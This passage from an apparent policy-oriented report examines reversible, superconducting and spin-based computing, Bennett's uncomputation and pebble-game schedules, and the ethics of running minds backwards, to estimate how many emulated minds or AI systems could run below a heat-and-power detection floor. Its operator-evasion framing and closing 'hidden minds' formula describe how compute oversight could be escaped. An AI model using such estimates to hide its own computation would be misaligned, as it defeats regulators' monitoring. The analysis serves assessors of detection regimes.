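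If the power is fixed instead, as it would be for an operator who must stay under a detection floor, the formula becomes R = √(PM/a), so a hundred times more hardware gives only ten times more computing.

Leakage limits how much power can be saved by running more chips more slowly. Suppose one reversible chip at full speed could replace an H100 and gave off the same 1,000 watts, of which 0.1 watts was leakage. A hundred such chips at a hundredth of the speed would lose 10 watts to resistance and 10 watts to leakage, 20 watts in total. With 1,000 chips at a thousandth of the speed, the resistive loss would fall to 1 watt, but leakage would rise to 100 watts. This hypothetical technology could therefore cut power by at most a factor of 50, and using more than 100 chips would make the heat and power draw easier to detect.

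The work must also be divisible among many slow devices. Earley and her colleagues see AI as a good match because its calculations already run in parallel. Brain emulation should suit slow hardware too. If a simulation updates its neurons 1,000 times a second, a chip running at a million cycles a second has 1,000 cycles for each update. So an emulated mind could in principle run at normal speed on chips about a thousand times slower than today's, if signals between the chips arrived quickly enough.

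Cost is a stronger constraint. The 100 chips in the example save 980 watts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about $860 a year. To break even, each of the 99 extra chips would have to cost less than $9 a year to own. An H100 has typically sold for tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody would buy such chips at anything like today's prices just to cut an electricity bill. Someone who wanted to avoid detection might pay much more, but they would have to acquire 100 times as many chips, so tracking chip sales would become more useful as heat detection became less reliable.

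The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world where this balance has shifted. Emulated minds run largely on reversible hardware, and the hardware's owners weigh the price of more hardware against the cost of energy and cooling. By the formula for P, total cost is lowest when spending on energy equals spending on hardware, and Frank's talk likewise puts the optimum where the two are similar. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, owners would use ten times as many devices, each at a tenth of the speed, and the same work would produce a tenth of the heat.

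Ordinary commercial pressure could therefore reduce the heat from each mind without anyone trying to hide it, but only after hardware became very cheap. Frank argues that nothing prevents manufacturing costs from continuing to fall, but this is an economic forecast that does not follow from the physics of reversible computing.

### Questions to ask about a claimed saving

Anyone who has to decide whether a new reversible chip weakens a heat and power check can start with these questions:

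- Did someone measure the saving on a finished chip, or simulate it? Kahn notes that extra components and longer circuit paths eroded some of the savings of MIT's prototype chips in the 1990s. A measurement by a laboratory with no stake in the company would be worth more than either kind of company figure.
- What was the chip compared with? Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that a fair comparison needs a conventional CMOS chip that performs the same computation with a standard circuit style and clock. A reversible circuit with its energy recovery switched off is an easier opponent.
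- At what speed does the saving appear? Thornton considers an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit meaningless without one. The conventional chip should also have the chance to run slowly, since it could then use a lower voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut its switching energy about 12-fold.
- Does the figure include the resonator, the circuits that control it, and the wires that distribute the power clock? A power meter outside the building records all of their losses, even if the chip itself stays cool.
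- How many devices does the saving require? A 100-fold reduction in heat that takes 100 times as much silicon may be physically sound and still far too expensive.
- What share of the computer's power does it affect? In Vaire's *A software-first paradigm for computing architectures*, the company plans to use reversible logic for repetitive calculations and ordinary CMOS for control. If reversible circuits replace parts that used half of a machine's power, even a perfect saving there only halves the total. A 4,000-fold gain in 90% of the machine reduces its power by slightly less than tenfold.

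## Judging superconducting and other cold devices

Resistance and leakage limit how much energy a reversible chip can save at room temperature. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, and circuits made from these superconductors avoid much of the energy loss. The best of them, cooled to 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, have moved bits using less energy than Landauer's limit. But a refrigerator has to move their heat into the room, and it adds far more heat of its own.

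### How a magnetic vortex carries a bit

A Josephson junction is a pair of superconductors separated by a layer so thin that current can pass through it. A steady current below a critical value flows with no voltage across the junction, so it produces no heat.

A superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, Φ₀ = 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds. In a line of junctions, one flux quantum and the current circulating around it form a Josephson vortex. The vortex holds together as it moves, so its presence or absence can represent a 1 or a 0.

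A small current through the junctions pushes the vortex along the line. Each time it passes a junction, the current source does this much work:

energy per shift = current through the junction × Φ₀

A junction driven at its critical current of 15 microamperes would use 3 × 10^-20 joules per shift, less than a thousandth of what the most efficient gates in ordinary chips use. A vortex that meets little friction needs far less current.

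### Shifting bits below Landauer's limit

In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) tested how little current could keep vortices circulating in a ring of 256 junctions, about 13 millimetres in circumference. They inserted up to 24 vortices with a small circuit called a flux pump, then measured the current and the resulting voltage, which shows how fast the vortices moved.

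Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvin is 4 × 10^-23 joules, which corresponds to about 20 nanoamperes per junction, or 5 microamperes for the whole ring. When the ring held ten or more vortices, they began to move at currents below this level. Tolpygo and colleagues think the vortices repel one another, which helps them get over small irregularities.

Friction grows with speed, so the energy lost per shift, which moves one vortex past one junction, rose as the vortices went faster. It reached Landauer's limit when a lap took about 0.7 nanoseconds, or 1.4 billion laps a second. A lap takes 256 shifts, so at that speed each vortex loses 256 times the limit on every lap. These figures leave out the energy used by the power supply and the cooling.

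The result breaks no physical law, because moving a vortex to the next junction erases no information. Landauer's limit would apply if the vortex were removed without a record of whether it had been there, because that would erase a bit.

This kind of ring is called a shift register, and it only moves bits. A computer must also combine them, so that one bit's new value depends on another's. Tolpygo and colleagues call shifting the simplest operation in computing. They treat a loss below the limit as a prerequisite for reversible logic, since every more complex operation also has to move data.

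They built a second ring to test parts intended for such logic. An nSQUID is a pair of junctions in a loop whose two arms have a negative magnetic coupling. As a vortex passes, the loop goes from one stable state to two and back, and a weak data signal can determine which of the two it takes. The second ring had 130 nSQUIDs in five groups, with ordinary junction pairs between them. Its lowest loss was about 16 times Landauer's limit.

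Tolpygo and colleagues suspect that the vortices sped up in the ordinary sections, slowed down among the nSQUIDs, and lost energy as they crossed between the two. Magnetic flux trapped in the chip also changed the result each time they cooled it, and they reported the best readings from several attempts. A better match between the sections might reduce the loss, but Tolpygo's team has not yet built the logic gates.

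### Logic with flux parametrons

Adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) logic is much closer to a working computer. Each element is a small superconducting loop with two junctions, and the direction of its current represents a 0 or a 1. An alternating supply current slowly turns the loop's single stable state into two, while a weak input current tips it towards one of them. The supply then returns the loop to a single state and recovers most of the energy, much as adiabatic CMOS recovers charge.

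Researchers measured 10^-20 joules per switch at 5 billion cycles a second in an early test, about 180 k_B T at 4 kelvin, according to *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018). By 2019 researchers in Japan had reached 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction in an 8-bit adder, or 24 k_B T (35 times Landauer's limit) at 4.2 kelvin. Switching energies below k_B T have so far come from simulations, such as those in *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019).

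*Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) explains why ordinary AQFP gates lose so much more energy than the Landauer limit. The basic gate takes a majority vote among three inputs. When one input is outvoted, the gate's output pushes back on the loop that supplied that input and leaves the loop in the higher-energy of its two states. The loop later drops to the lower state and releases the difference as heat.

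Herr's remedy is to copy each input before the vote, so that the loop that supplied it can reset gently. The circuit can then reuse the copy or erase it using close to the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. He calculates that normal manufacturing variation would raise the energy of each erasure to about seven times the limit. The circuits would also be slower and take up more space, so a chip would do roughly a thousandth as much computing per unit of area as conventional superconducting logic.

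The best-known working AQFP circuit is MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor with just over 20,000 junctions, compared with the H100's 80 billion transistors. Making larger circuits will be difficult, because when researchers tested circuits of about MANA's size, only 22% worked. Another problem is that the input level that separates a 0 from a 1 drifts from its intended value, as Kashiwagi and Yoshikawa describe in *Measurement and evaluation of threshold offset of adiabatic quantum flux parametron circuits*.

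AI programs and brain simulations consist largely of multiplications. In *Design and Demonstration of Array and Wallace-Tree Multiplier Families*, Hoshika, Takagi and colleagues wrote as recently as January 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an AQFP multiplier, and presented their own designs. AQFP technology may first be used to control quantum computers, which already need cooling. In *Ultralow-power coherent qubit control using AQFP logic at millikelvin temperatures*, Mukai, Tomonaga and colleagues (2026) used part of an AQFP controller to operate one quantum bit at a hundredth of a kelvin. Their estimate of 111 picowatts per quantum bit for the full controller comes from simulation.

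### Using momentum to compute faster

Adiabatic circuits save energy by changing slowly. James Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues are trying to save energy without slowing down by briefly storing information in motion. Suppose a marble in the left of two valleys represents 0 and one in the right represents 1. If the hill between the valleys disappears, either marble rolls to the other side. Both pass through the same halfway point, but in opposite directions, so their momentum preserves the bit. The hill then has to return at the right moment to catch the marble.

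*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) simulates this process in two coupled flux parametrons that hold one bit each. The operation flips the first bit if the second is 1, and sets the first bit to 1 if the second is 0, which erases the first bit's old value. The first bit ends up as 0 only if both started as 1, so the operation is a NAND gate, and enough NAND gates can perform any calculation.

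The fast version took about 76 picoseconds and used around 30 k_B T, with two errors in 10 million simulated runs. A slower version used about 16 k_B T. Tang and colleagues also ran a method that stores bits only by position. At the fast version's speed, it used 108 k_B T and failed 13% of the time. Using momentum therefore greatly improved the trade-off between speed and energy in the simulation, but even the slower version used far more than the theoretical minimum, which averages 0.35 k_B T because the gate erases one bit in half of all cases.

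The experimental evidence is much more limited. Tang and colleagues cite a test in which a vibrating mechanical beam flipped a single bit, but their own NAND gate has only been simulated. In 2022, Crutchfield said in Scientific American's *'Momentum Computing' Pushes Technology's Thermodynamic Limits* that small circuits could be feasible in a couple of years and full microprocessors within the decade. Frank cautioned in the same article that such approaches were "still a long way from becoming a practical technology", and the 2026 simulations give no reason to revise that judgement.

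### Using spins in germanium

In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes a device that needs no superconducting junctions. It stores each bit in the spin of a hole trapped in a tiny region of germanium called a quantum dot. A hole is a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge, and spin is a magnetic property that can point up or down. Loss also considers a version that uses electrons in silicon.

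The proposed gate has three spins in a row. Voltage pulses move the middle spin back and forth between two dots, and it turns about a different axis in each. The neighbouring spins change how fast it turns, and the pulses are timed so that it ends up flipped only if both neighbours point down. Repeating the gate undoes the flip, so the operation is reversible. With NOT gates and spare bits, the gate is enough to build any reversible computation.

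Each pulse loses some energy in the insulating material around the electrodes. Loss's estimate is 4 × 10^-22 joules per hop. A gate takes 12 hops, so it uses 4.8 × 10^-21 joules, about 125 times Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin. He calculates that smaller electrodes, better insulators and weaker pulses would reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.7 times the limit. However, his estimate suggests that stable operation at 4 kelvin needs stronger pulses than these, which would raise the range to between 0.25 and 1.6 times the limit.

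Nobody has built this gate. Experimenters have moved and rotated single spins very accurately in germanium, but mostly at temperatures far below 4 kelvin. In the main simulated design, the gate took 172 nanoseconds and gave the wrong result up to 0.53% of the time. An ordinary program could not tolerate so many errors, so Loss considers running up to 81 copies of each calculation and taking majority votes.

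These copies use up most of the advantage. Even with them included, Loss estimates that the 125-times gate would use about a thousand times less energy than a CMOS version at its lowest practical switching energy. That estimate excludes refrigeration. By his figures, removing each watt of heat takes about 330 watts of electricity, which reduces the saving to about threefold. The improved design could save much more, but only if the insulating materials perform as he assumes.

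### The cost of cooling

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 4.2 kelvin might seem able to erase bits for a seventieth of the energy it would need in a warm room. The refrigerator cancels this gain. Even an ideal one obeys the second law of thermodynamics, which gives:

heat released outside = heat removed from the cold part × (outside temperature / cold temperature)

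When the computer is at 4.2 kelvin and the outside is at 300 kelvin, the multiplier is about 71. Erasing one bit releases at least 4 × 10^-23 joules inside, which becomes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules outside, the same as the limit for a computer at room temperature. Cooling the computer further does not lower this minimum. At 0.01 kelvin, the multiplier is 30,000, and Mukai and colleagues note that refrigerators at that temperature typically remove only 10 to 100 microwatts of heat.

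Real refrigerators use considerably more power than ideal ones. Loss uses a coefficient of performance (heat removed divided by electricity used) of about 0.003 at 4 kelvin, based on a 2019 review of helium refrigeration. At that efficiency, removing one watt of heat takes about 330 watts of electricity, while an ideal refrigerator would need 74. With a real refrigerator, erasing a bit at 4 kelvin therefore takes four to five times as much energy as the room-temperature limit.

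The table applies this factor of 330 to each device. The steps are not equivalent, since a shift does much less than a logic gate.

| Step | Evidence | Joules at about 4 K | Joules of electricity for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift past one junction, plain ring at 1.4 GHz | Measured | 4 × 10^-23 | 1.3 × 10^-20 |
| Shift past one junction pair, nSQUID ring | Measured | 6 × 10^-22 | 2 × 10^-19 |
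| AQFP switching, per junction | Measured | 1.4 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-19 |
| Erasing a bit in Herr's AQFP design | Calculated | 3 × 10^-22 | 9 × 10^-20 |
| Momentum NAND gate, slow version | Simulated | 9 × 10^-22 | 3 × 10^-19 |
| Loss's spin gate, present materials | Calculated | 5 × 10^-21 | 1.6 × 10^-18 |
| Loss's spin gate, improved design | Calculated | 4 × 10^-24 to 6 × 10^-23 | 10^-21 to 2 × 10^-20 |

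Even including the energy used for cooling, these energies are far below the 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules that a gate uses in a modern chip. The difference is largest for moving data. The junctions in the plain ring are 50 micrometres apart. Charging and discharging an ordinary chip wire of that length takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, nearly 400,000 times as much as one shift, including cooling.

Complete computers would save less. IEEE Spectrum's *Superconducting Microprocessors?* reports a claim by MANA's developers that it uses 80 times less energy than a comparable semiconductor chip, including cooling. Kashiwagi and Yoshikawa estimate that AQFP circuits use five to six orders of magnitude less switching power than CMOS, or 300 to 3,000 times less after accounting for cooling. Ordinary chips may improve about 200-fold before they reach their limit, so an 80-fold advantage over today's chips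 might not last.

A rough calculation for the reference mind, leaving out memory, supports the same conclusion. If each of its 10^15 operations a second switched 10,000 junctions at the measured AQFP energy, the chips would give off 14 milliwatts. Cooling them would take about 5 watts, the same as the estimate for the best possible ordinary chips. At 5 billion cycles a second, this machine would need 2 billion junctions, 100,000 times as many as MANA has.

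### What a sensor outside would register

A heat sensor outside the building would register the refrigerator, since nearly all the heat comes from its compressors. A refrigerator also has to run when the computer is idle, because heat leaks in along cables and through the insulation. The total is roughly:

site power = constant refrigerator load + 330 × heat from the cold chips + power for equipment at room temperature

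The constant load matters most at small sites. Using 330 watts of power to remove each watt of heat is about a fifth as efficient as an ideal refrigerator, which is realistic for a large helium plant, but small coolers are much less efficient. For example, a laboratory-sized cooler might draw 10 kW and remove up to 1.5 watts at 4 kelvin. If it cooled only one reference mind, that mind would use 10 kW, ten times as much as on today's chips. At full capacity, it could cool chips running about 100 minds, each giving off 14 milliwatts, and would draw roughly 100 watts per mind. Only a large plant would reduce this to about 5 watts per mind.

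Unlike a room-temperature reversible computer, superconducting hardware therefore has a minimum heat signature, however little energy its logic uses. Even so, one 10 kW cooler would be far below the 100 kW floor, and an observer who noticed its heat could not tell from that alone that the building contained a superconducting computer.

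## Counting the cost of running a mind without erasing

Reversible hardware saves energy only while its program avoids erasing information, and ordinary programs erase constantly. To run a mind on reversible hardware, programmers would have to clear its intermediate results some other way. The practical methods need extra memory, extra steps or both, which raises the power needed per mind again.

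### Uncomputation

Landauer once considered a computer that deleted nothing and kept a record of every operation. As Quanta Magazine recounts, he saw that the records would quickly fill its memory and decided that reversible computing was a dead end. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer does three things:

- It runs the calculation forward and records enough history to retrace each step.
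- It copies the answer onto blank memory.
- It runs the calculation backwards, so that each step removes its own record.

Computer scientists call the backward run uncomputation. When it finishes, the memory holds only the original input and the answer. The computer has erased nothing, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum for the heat it releases. The whole procedure takes about twice as long as the forward calculation alone.

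Until the backward run begins, the computer must store the whole history. Li, Tromp and Vitányi explain in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* (1998) that the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the reference mind loses one bit in each of its 10^15 operations a second. One second of its history would fill 125 terabytes, and one day would fill almost 11 million terabytes. Recording only the steps that lose information would slow this growth, but the history would still grow for as long as the mind ran.

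Bennett reduced the memory needed in 1989 by dividing the calculation into segments. After each segment, the computer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its complete state, and uncomputes the detailed history that led to it. The checkpoints also accumulate, and the computer can uncompute one only if it still has an earlier checkpoint to work from.

### The pebble game

Bennett suggested treating the job of managing checkpoints as a game. The player has a row of numbered squares and a limited supply of pebbles. Each square's number is a count of steps, and a pebble on the square means that the computer has the state of the calculation after that many steps in memory. Square 0, the input, always has a pebble.

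The player may place a pebble on a square, or remove one from it, only if the square before it has a pebble. This is because the computer needs the previous state to compute the next one or to uncompute it. The player wins when the only pebbles on the row are the fixed one on square 0 and one on the last square.

Three pebbles are enough to reach square 4, in nine moves:

1. Place a pebble on square 1, place one on square 2, and remove the one on square 1.
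2. Place a pebble on square 3, place one on square 4, and remove the one on square 3.
3. Place a pebble on square 1 again, remove the one on square 2, and remove the one on square 1.

Most of the extra work is in the last three moves. The pebble on square 2 is no longer needed, but the player can't remove it without first putting a pebble back on square 1.

With S pebbles, a clean finish is possible only up to 2^(S-1) steps, a limit that Thumann and Soloveichik call the memory wall. Each extra pebble doubles this distance and nearly triples the number of moves. The fewest possible moves follow from a formula that E. Knill published in 1995:

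| Checkpoints in memory | Longest clean calculation | Fewest moves | Moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 steps | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 steps | 9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 8 steps | 25 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 16 steps | 71 | 4.4 |

A player who leaves pebbles behind can get almost twice as far, to square 2^S − 1. But this fills the memory with old checkpoints, which a mind has to clear to keep thinking.

Li and colleagues prove that no strategy within the game gets further with the same number of pebbles. They also describe a method outside the game, by Lange, McKenzie and Tapp, that needs very little extra memory. It cycles through every starting state that would have led to the same result, which can take exponentially longer than the original calculation, so it is too slow for anything as large as a mind. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* gives a range of compromises between this method and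 Bennett's. It leaves open whether a reversible program can be nearly as fast as an ordinary one while using nearly as little memory.

### Choosing when to erase

A computer that occasionally erases a checkpoint can keep running when it would otherwise run out of memory. Li and Vitányi studied this trade-off between erasure and memory in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*. With Tromp, they later showed that when memory is limited, the erasures must happen at particular moments during the calculation and can't all be left until the end.

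These studies counted erasures as the energy cost and treated reversible moves as free. Thumann and Soloveichik gave both a price. Their result depends on the ratio between the two:

λ = energy to erase one checkpoint / energy lost in one reversible move

They proved that a long calculation uses the least energy if it repeats the same pattern. The computer keeps one checkpoint as a starting point, advances B steps using its other S − 1 checkpoints, and reversibly clears everything in between. It then erases the old starting point and begins again from the new one. If F is the number of reversible moves in a block and each reversible move costs one unit, then:

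cost per step = (F + λ) / B

Suppose the computer has room for four checkpoints and erasing one costs as much as eight reversible moves. Three checkpoints are available for the work within a block, so a block can be at most four steps long:

| Steps per block | Reversible moves | Cost of the erasure | Total | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 4.33 |
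| 4 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 4.25 |

A one-step block erases every old checkpoint and uses 9 units per step. The four-step block, with the nine-move schedule described above, uses 4.25, less than half as much. This is only slightly less than the three-step block uses, and the three-step block becomes the better choice if λ falls below 7.

More memory allows longer blocks, but the longest block does not always use the least energy. With eight checkpoints, a block can be up to 64 steps long, but Thumann and Soloveichik find that the best length is only seven steps when λ is 5, and 22 when λ is 50. At λ = 50, using 22-step blocks cuts energy use from 51 units a step to about 5.6. At λ = 5, a program that erases as rarely as possible can use more energy than one that erases every checkpoint, because it makes so many moves to avoid erasure.

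When λ is below 1, erasing a checkpoint takes less energy than removing it reversibly. The most energy-efficient program therefore computes the next state, erases the old one and repeats. It needs memory for only two checkpoints, and adding more saves no energy.

Speed can push λ below 1. Both kinds of operation lose more energy when they are fast, but the price of erasing also includes the minimum set by Landauer's limit, which does not depend on speed. In Thumann and Soloveichik's model:

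λ = (τ × E_L + bα) / β

Here τ is the time allowed for one operation, E_L is the minimum heat from erasing a checkpoint of b bits, and α and β describe how much extra energy the device loses by hurrying an erasure or a reversible move, respectively. λ rises as τ gets longer, because reversible moves then lose less energy, and approaches bα/β as τ gets shorter. If bα/β is less than 1, a fast enough machine saves energy by erasing everything. Otherwise, erasing never saves energy.

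### Applying the result to a mind

However slowly the computer runs, it must still erase one starting point per block, and a block can be at most 2^(S-2) steps long. The minimum heat is therefore:

minimum heat per step = E_L / 2^(S-2)

Each additional checkpoint halves this minimum. Suppose a mind has a state of 10^15 bits and advances 1,000 steps a second. Erasing every old checkpoint means erasing 10^18 bits a second, which releases at least 3 milliwatts at room temperature. With eight checkpoints, the computer needs to erase only one checkpoint every 64 steps, and the minimum falls to about 45 microwatts. Each checkpoint takes up 125 terabytes, so eight take up a petabyte.

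The 3 milliwatts match the earlier minimum for the heavy mind, which also erases 10^18 bits a second. That figure is a thousand times too high for the reference mind, because it performs only 10^12 operations per step and most of its state would not change between checkpoints. The state might also be larger than assumed. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network would multiply every figure by 64, to 0.18 watts with constant erasure, 3 milliwatts with eight checkpoints, and 64 petabytes of memory.

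Only an infinitely slow computer could reach these minimums. At any real speed, the reversible moves also lose energy, usually far more than Landauer's limit requires for the erasures. In the earlier silicon example, gradually charging a small capacitor over one nanosecond lost 10^-17 joules. If each step did this once for each of the 10^15 bits, the reversible moves would release at least 10 watts, more than 200,000 times the 45-microwatt minimum. Slower ramps and transistors with very low leakage could reduce this to about 0.2 watts, still several thousand times the minimum.

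Uncomputation is still worthwhile on such a chip, because real silicon uses far more energy to erase a bit than Landauer's limit requires. Suddenly discharging the same capacitor loses about 10^-15 joules, so λ is roughly 100. Erasing every checkpoint would then use about 1,000 watts. With eight checkpoints and blocks of 22 steps, the total would be just under 80 watts, including about 33 watts for the reversible moves. Uncomputation would therefore cut power use more than tenfold, compared with the 64-fold reduction calculated from the minimums.

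Bennett's method makes 729 reversible moves in a 64-step block, or about 11 per step. If the mind must run at its intended speed, the computer has to make each move in an eleventh of the time allowed for a step, so each move loses 11 times as much energy. With 11 times as many moves, the total loss per step is about 120 times that of a single move spread over the whole step. Knill's schedule needs somewhat fewer moves but has the same problem. To reduce the loss, the operator can spread the work over several times as much hardware, or use shorter blocks and erase more often.

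Thumann and Soloveichik leave out the energy for storing bits, moving data around the machine and running the clock, which could be large for a mind with a petabyte of checkpoints. They also don't consider saving only the parts of a state that have changed, which would reduce energy use. Their proof concerns the best schedule under stated energy assumptions, and how much energy a real mind would save depends on hardware that nobody has built.

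### What a continuing mind must erase

Bennett's method suits a calculation that starts with a question and ends with an answer. A mind has no final answer. It takes in new information for as long as it runs, and unless its memory keeps growing, it must eventually lose as much as it takes in. If the program follows fixed rules, the balance is:

bits lost per second = new bits taken in per second − growth in stored information per second

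Suppose a mind receives 10^7 bits a second that it could not have predicted, a rough figure based on the human eye. A memory of 10^15 bits could store all of them for about three years before filling up. The mind would then have to erase 10^7 bits a second, which by Landauer's limit releases at least 3 × 10^-14 watts of heat, too little for any sensor outside the building to detect.

A mind in a virtual environment might need to erase even less. The computer calculates what such a mind sees, so it can uncompute the scene along with everything else. Only information from outside the computer, such as a conversation with a person, adds bits that the program cannot regenerate.

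Learning does not have to erase information either. If the program strengthens a simulated synapse by 0.1 and can still work out that it did so, it can undo the change by subtracting 0.1. It erases information if it sets the synapse to its maximum strength whatever the previous value was, because different previous values then lead to the same result. Forgetting a face for good also erases information, since nothing left in the mind or its records would let the computer reconstruct it.

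Random numbers and hardware errors also count as new bits. Simulated neurons may need random noise to behave like real ones. A program can calculate random-looking numbers from a short stored seed and later uncompute them, but numbers from a physical source stay in memory until the computer erases them. If each of 10^15 synapses used one bit from a physical source every second, erasing those bits would release at least 3 microwatts.

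Correcting errors could release more heat. A computer that runs backwards from a wrong state does not return to a blank memory, so it has to find and correct mistakes as it runs, then erase its records of them. At an error rate of 0.53%, the upper figure for Loss's spin gate, a record of where the errors occurred contains about 0.05 bits per gate on average. A mind that used 10^18 of these gates a second would have to release about 140 microwatts of heat to erase the records, three times the 45-microwatt minimum. More reliable gates would reduce the heat from erasing these records almost to nothing.

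The 45-microwatt minimum is far higher than physics requires for a mind that loses only 10^7 bits a second, because it assumes that the computer resets each old checkpoint without using the new one. In 64 steps the mind takes in only 640,000 bits, so nearly everything in the old checkpoint is still implicit in the new one. Thumann and Soloveichik acknowledge that a reset designed for a particular program could use less energy. Such a reset would have to reconstruct almost the whole earlier state from the later one, and it is unknown whether any program could do this quickly for a mind.

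### When a mind runs backwards

Uncomputation would put a mind through the same moments more than once, though the mind would remember each moment only once. In the nine-move schedule, the computer runs the first step twice forward and twice backward. In a 64-step block under Bennett's method, it runs each step an average of nearly six times in each direction.

If Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs produce twice the experience applies to repeated steps, a mind on reversible hardware has several times as much experience as it remembers. Regulators enforcing a limit on the number of minds could count it once, however often its hardware repeats a step, but regulators trying to prevent suffering would need to know whether the repeated steps add to it.

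Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (2014), which he billed as entertainment, describes a quantum computer that simulates a brain and then uncomputes the simulation. During the uncomputing, the brain might have the same thoughts and feelings a second time, and they might differ because they happen in reverse. Or there might be no experience at all, since the whole procedure leaves the computer as it started.

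Davenport and Olum (2010) reached a similar puzzle from cosmology in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* They imagine 1,010 computers that each simulate a human brain. Ten are ordinary, while the other 1,000 think for a while and then "unthink" their thoughts by stepping backwards to the beginning. A simulated person knows that she is in one of these computers but not which one. If the reversing computers count as observers, the odds are 100 to 1 that she is in one of them, but if they don't, she must be in an ordinary one.

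The argument against counting such minds as observers is that a perfectly reversed computation leaves no trace of its thoughts. But if someone stopped the computer just before it began reversing and opened it, the brain it was running would clearly have been thinking. If reversed thoughts don't count, then whether the brain's earlier thoughts were real depends on a choice made after it had them. Davenport and Olum find neither answer entirely satisfactory. They also suggest that if the forward half counts as an observer, the backward half could count as a second one whose time runs the other way.

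The argument from a missing trace concerns reversing computers that are perfectly isolated and produce no output. A hidden mind that worked for its owner would leave results behind and carry memories from one block to the next. The argument does not apply to its forward run, which would have these lasting effects. The backward run is harder to judge because its only purpose is to remove intermediate results.

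Whether running a mind's computation backward repeats its experience may depend on which states bring about which. *timeless flow of consciousness* (Pruss 2020) imagines a system of perfectly rigid gears that carries out all the computations of a lifetime with one turn of a crank. The states all occur at once, but some still explain others. If experience depends on this explanatory order, a backward run differs from a forward one. In a forward run, an injury causes pain, and the pain causes a memory. In a backward run, the computer uses the memory to reconstruct the pain, and the pain to reconstruct the moment before the injury. Someone who thinks a mental state depends on its causes and effects could deny that the reconstructed state is pain, while someone who thinks the sequence of states is enough would have to count the pain again.

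Reversal would matter ethically even if it left no experience behind. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, asks who could be said to have had an experience once a process has removed all physical evidence of it. The paper takes no position on whether consciousness requires irreversible processes, but it calls it deeply problematic to manipulate a conscious being in order to erase its experience.

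### Whether consciousness needs irreversible processes

Aaronson then explores the view that consciousness requires irreversible decoherence, which would exclude perfectly reversible minds. Decoherence is the process by which a quantum system leaves traces of its state in its surroundings, for instance in escaping light. It becomes irreversible when nobody can gather those traces up again. On this view, a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records. A quantum computer that simulated a brain and then perfectly reversed the simulation would not meet this condition, so the question of whether the brain experienced everything twice would not arise.

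Aaronson presents this as speculation and says he has no independent argument for it that he finds convincing. The view is appealing because it would resolve several puzzles at once, such as how many consciousnesses result when a computer runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. Under this view, there are three only if the runs are tied to different decoherence events. The same question would arise for Loss's gates, which might need up to 81 copies of each calculation.

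He also considers the objection that his view would permit cruelty to a machine that pleaded for its life. He replies that killing normally means doing something irreversible, whereas the machine's operator could restore it from a backup or even uncompute its torture. That answer helps only if the operator reverses the harm, and it is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks suffering is bad while it lasts.

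A functionalist would reject the condition itself. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what the system is made of. A reversible program can pass through the same mental states as an ordinary one and give the same answers, differing only in how it stores and clears its records. On this view, if the ordinary program is conscious, so is the forward run of the reversible one.

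*Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) states a related principle based on conversation: if another party persuasively shows honesty and a cognitive ability at least equal to one's own, it has conscious thoughts as real as one's own. A mind on reversible hardware could pass this test as easily as any other. The principle gives weaker evidence about a backward run, because nobody can talk with the mind during it.

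Aaronson's condition raises a further difficulty because, as he accepted in his talk, one might need to look billions of years ahead to know whether a process was truly irreversible. A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* imagines a simulated person called Alice, whose thinking passes disorder into a simulated room. A random event then decides whether the disorder escapes into space or the computer runs everything backwards. The physical events are the same up to that moment, so the commenter finds it absurd to say that Alice was conscious in one case and not in the other. The proposed solution is to ask only whether Alice's thinking is irreversible locally, while it happens.

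Real reversible chips would be less isolated than the machines in these arguments. They would leak heat, correct errors and occasionally erase a checkpoint, all of which leave lasting traces. This may not satisfy Aaronson, who wants irreversible amplification to be intrinsic to how the mind works. He doubts that a system can be conscious if an outsider can capture everything relevant about it in a digital description and copy it exactly. That would exclude every copyable digital mind, including those on ordinary chips. A society that accepted his condition would have no reason to license any copyable mind, so it could not use the condition to exempt only the reversible ones.

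## Estimating how many minds could go unseen

An assessor who wants a number has to choose four inputs: a detection floor, a mind, a type of hardware, and an overhead for everything a site powers besides its AI chips. The number of minds that one site could run just below the floor is then:

hidden minds = detection floor / (operations per second × joules per operation × overhead)

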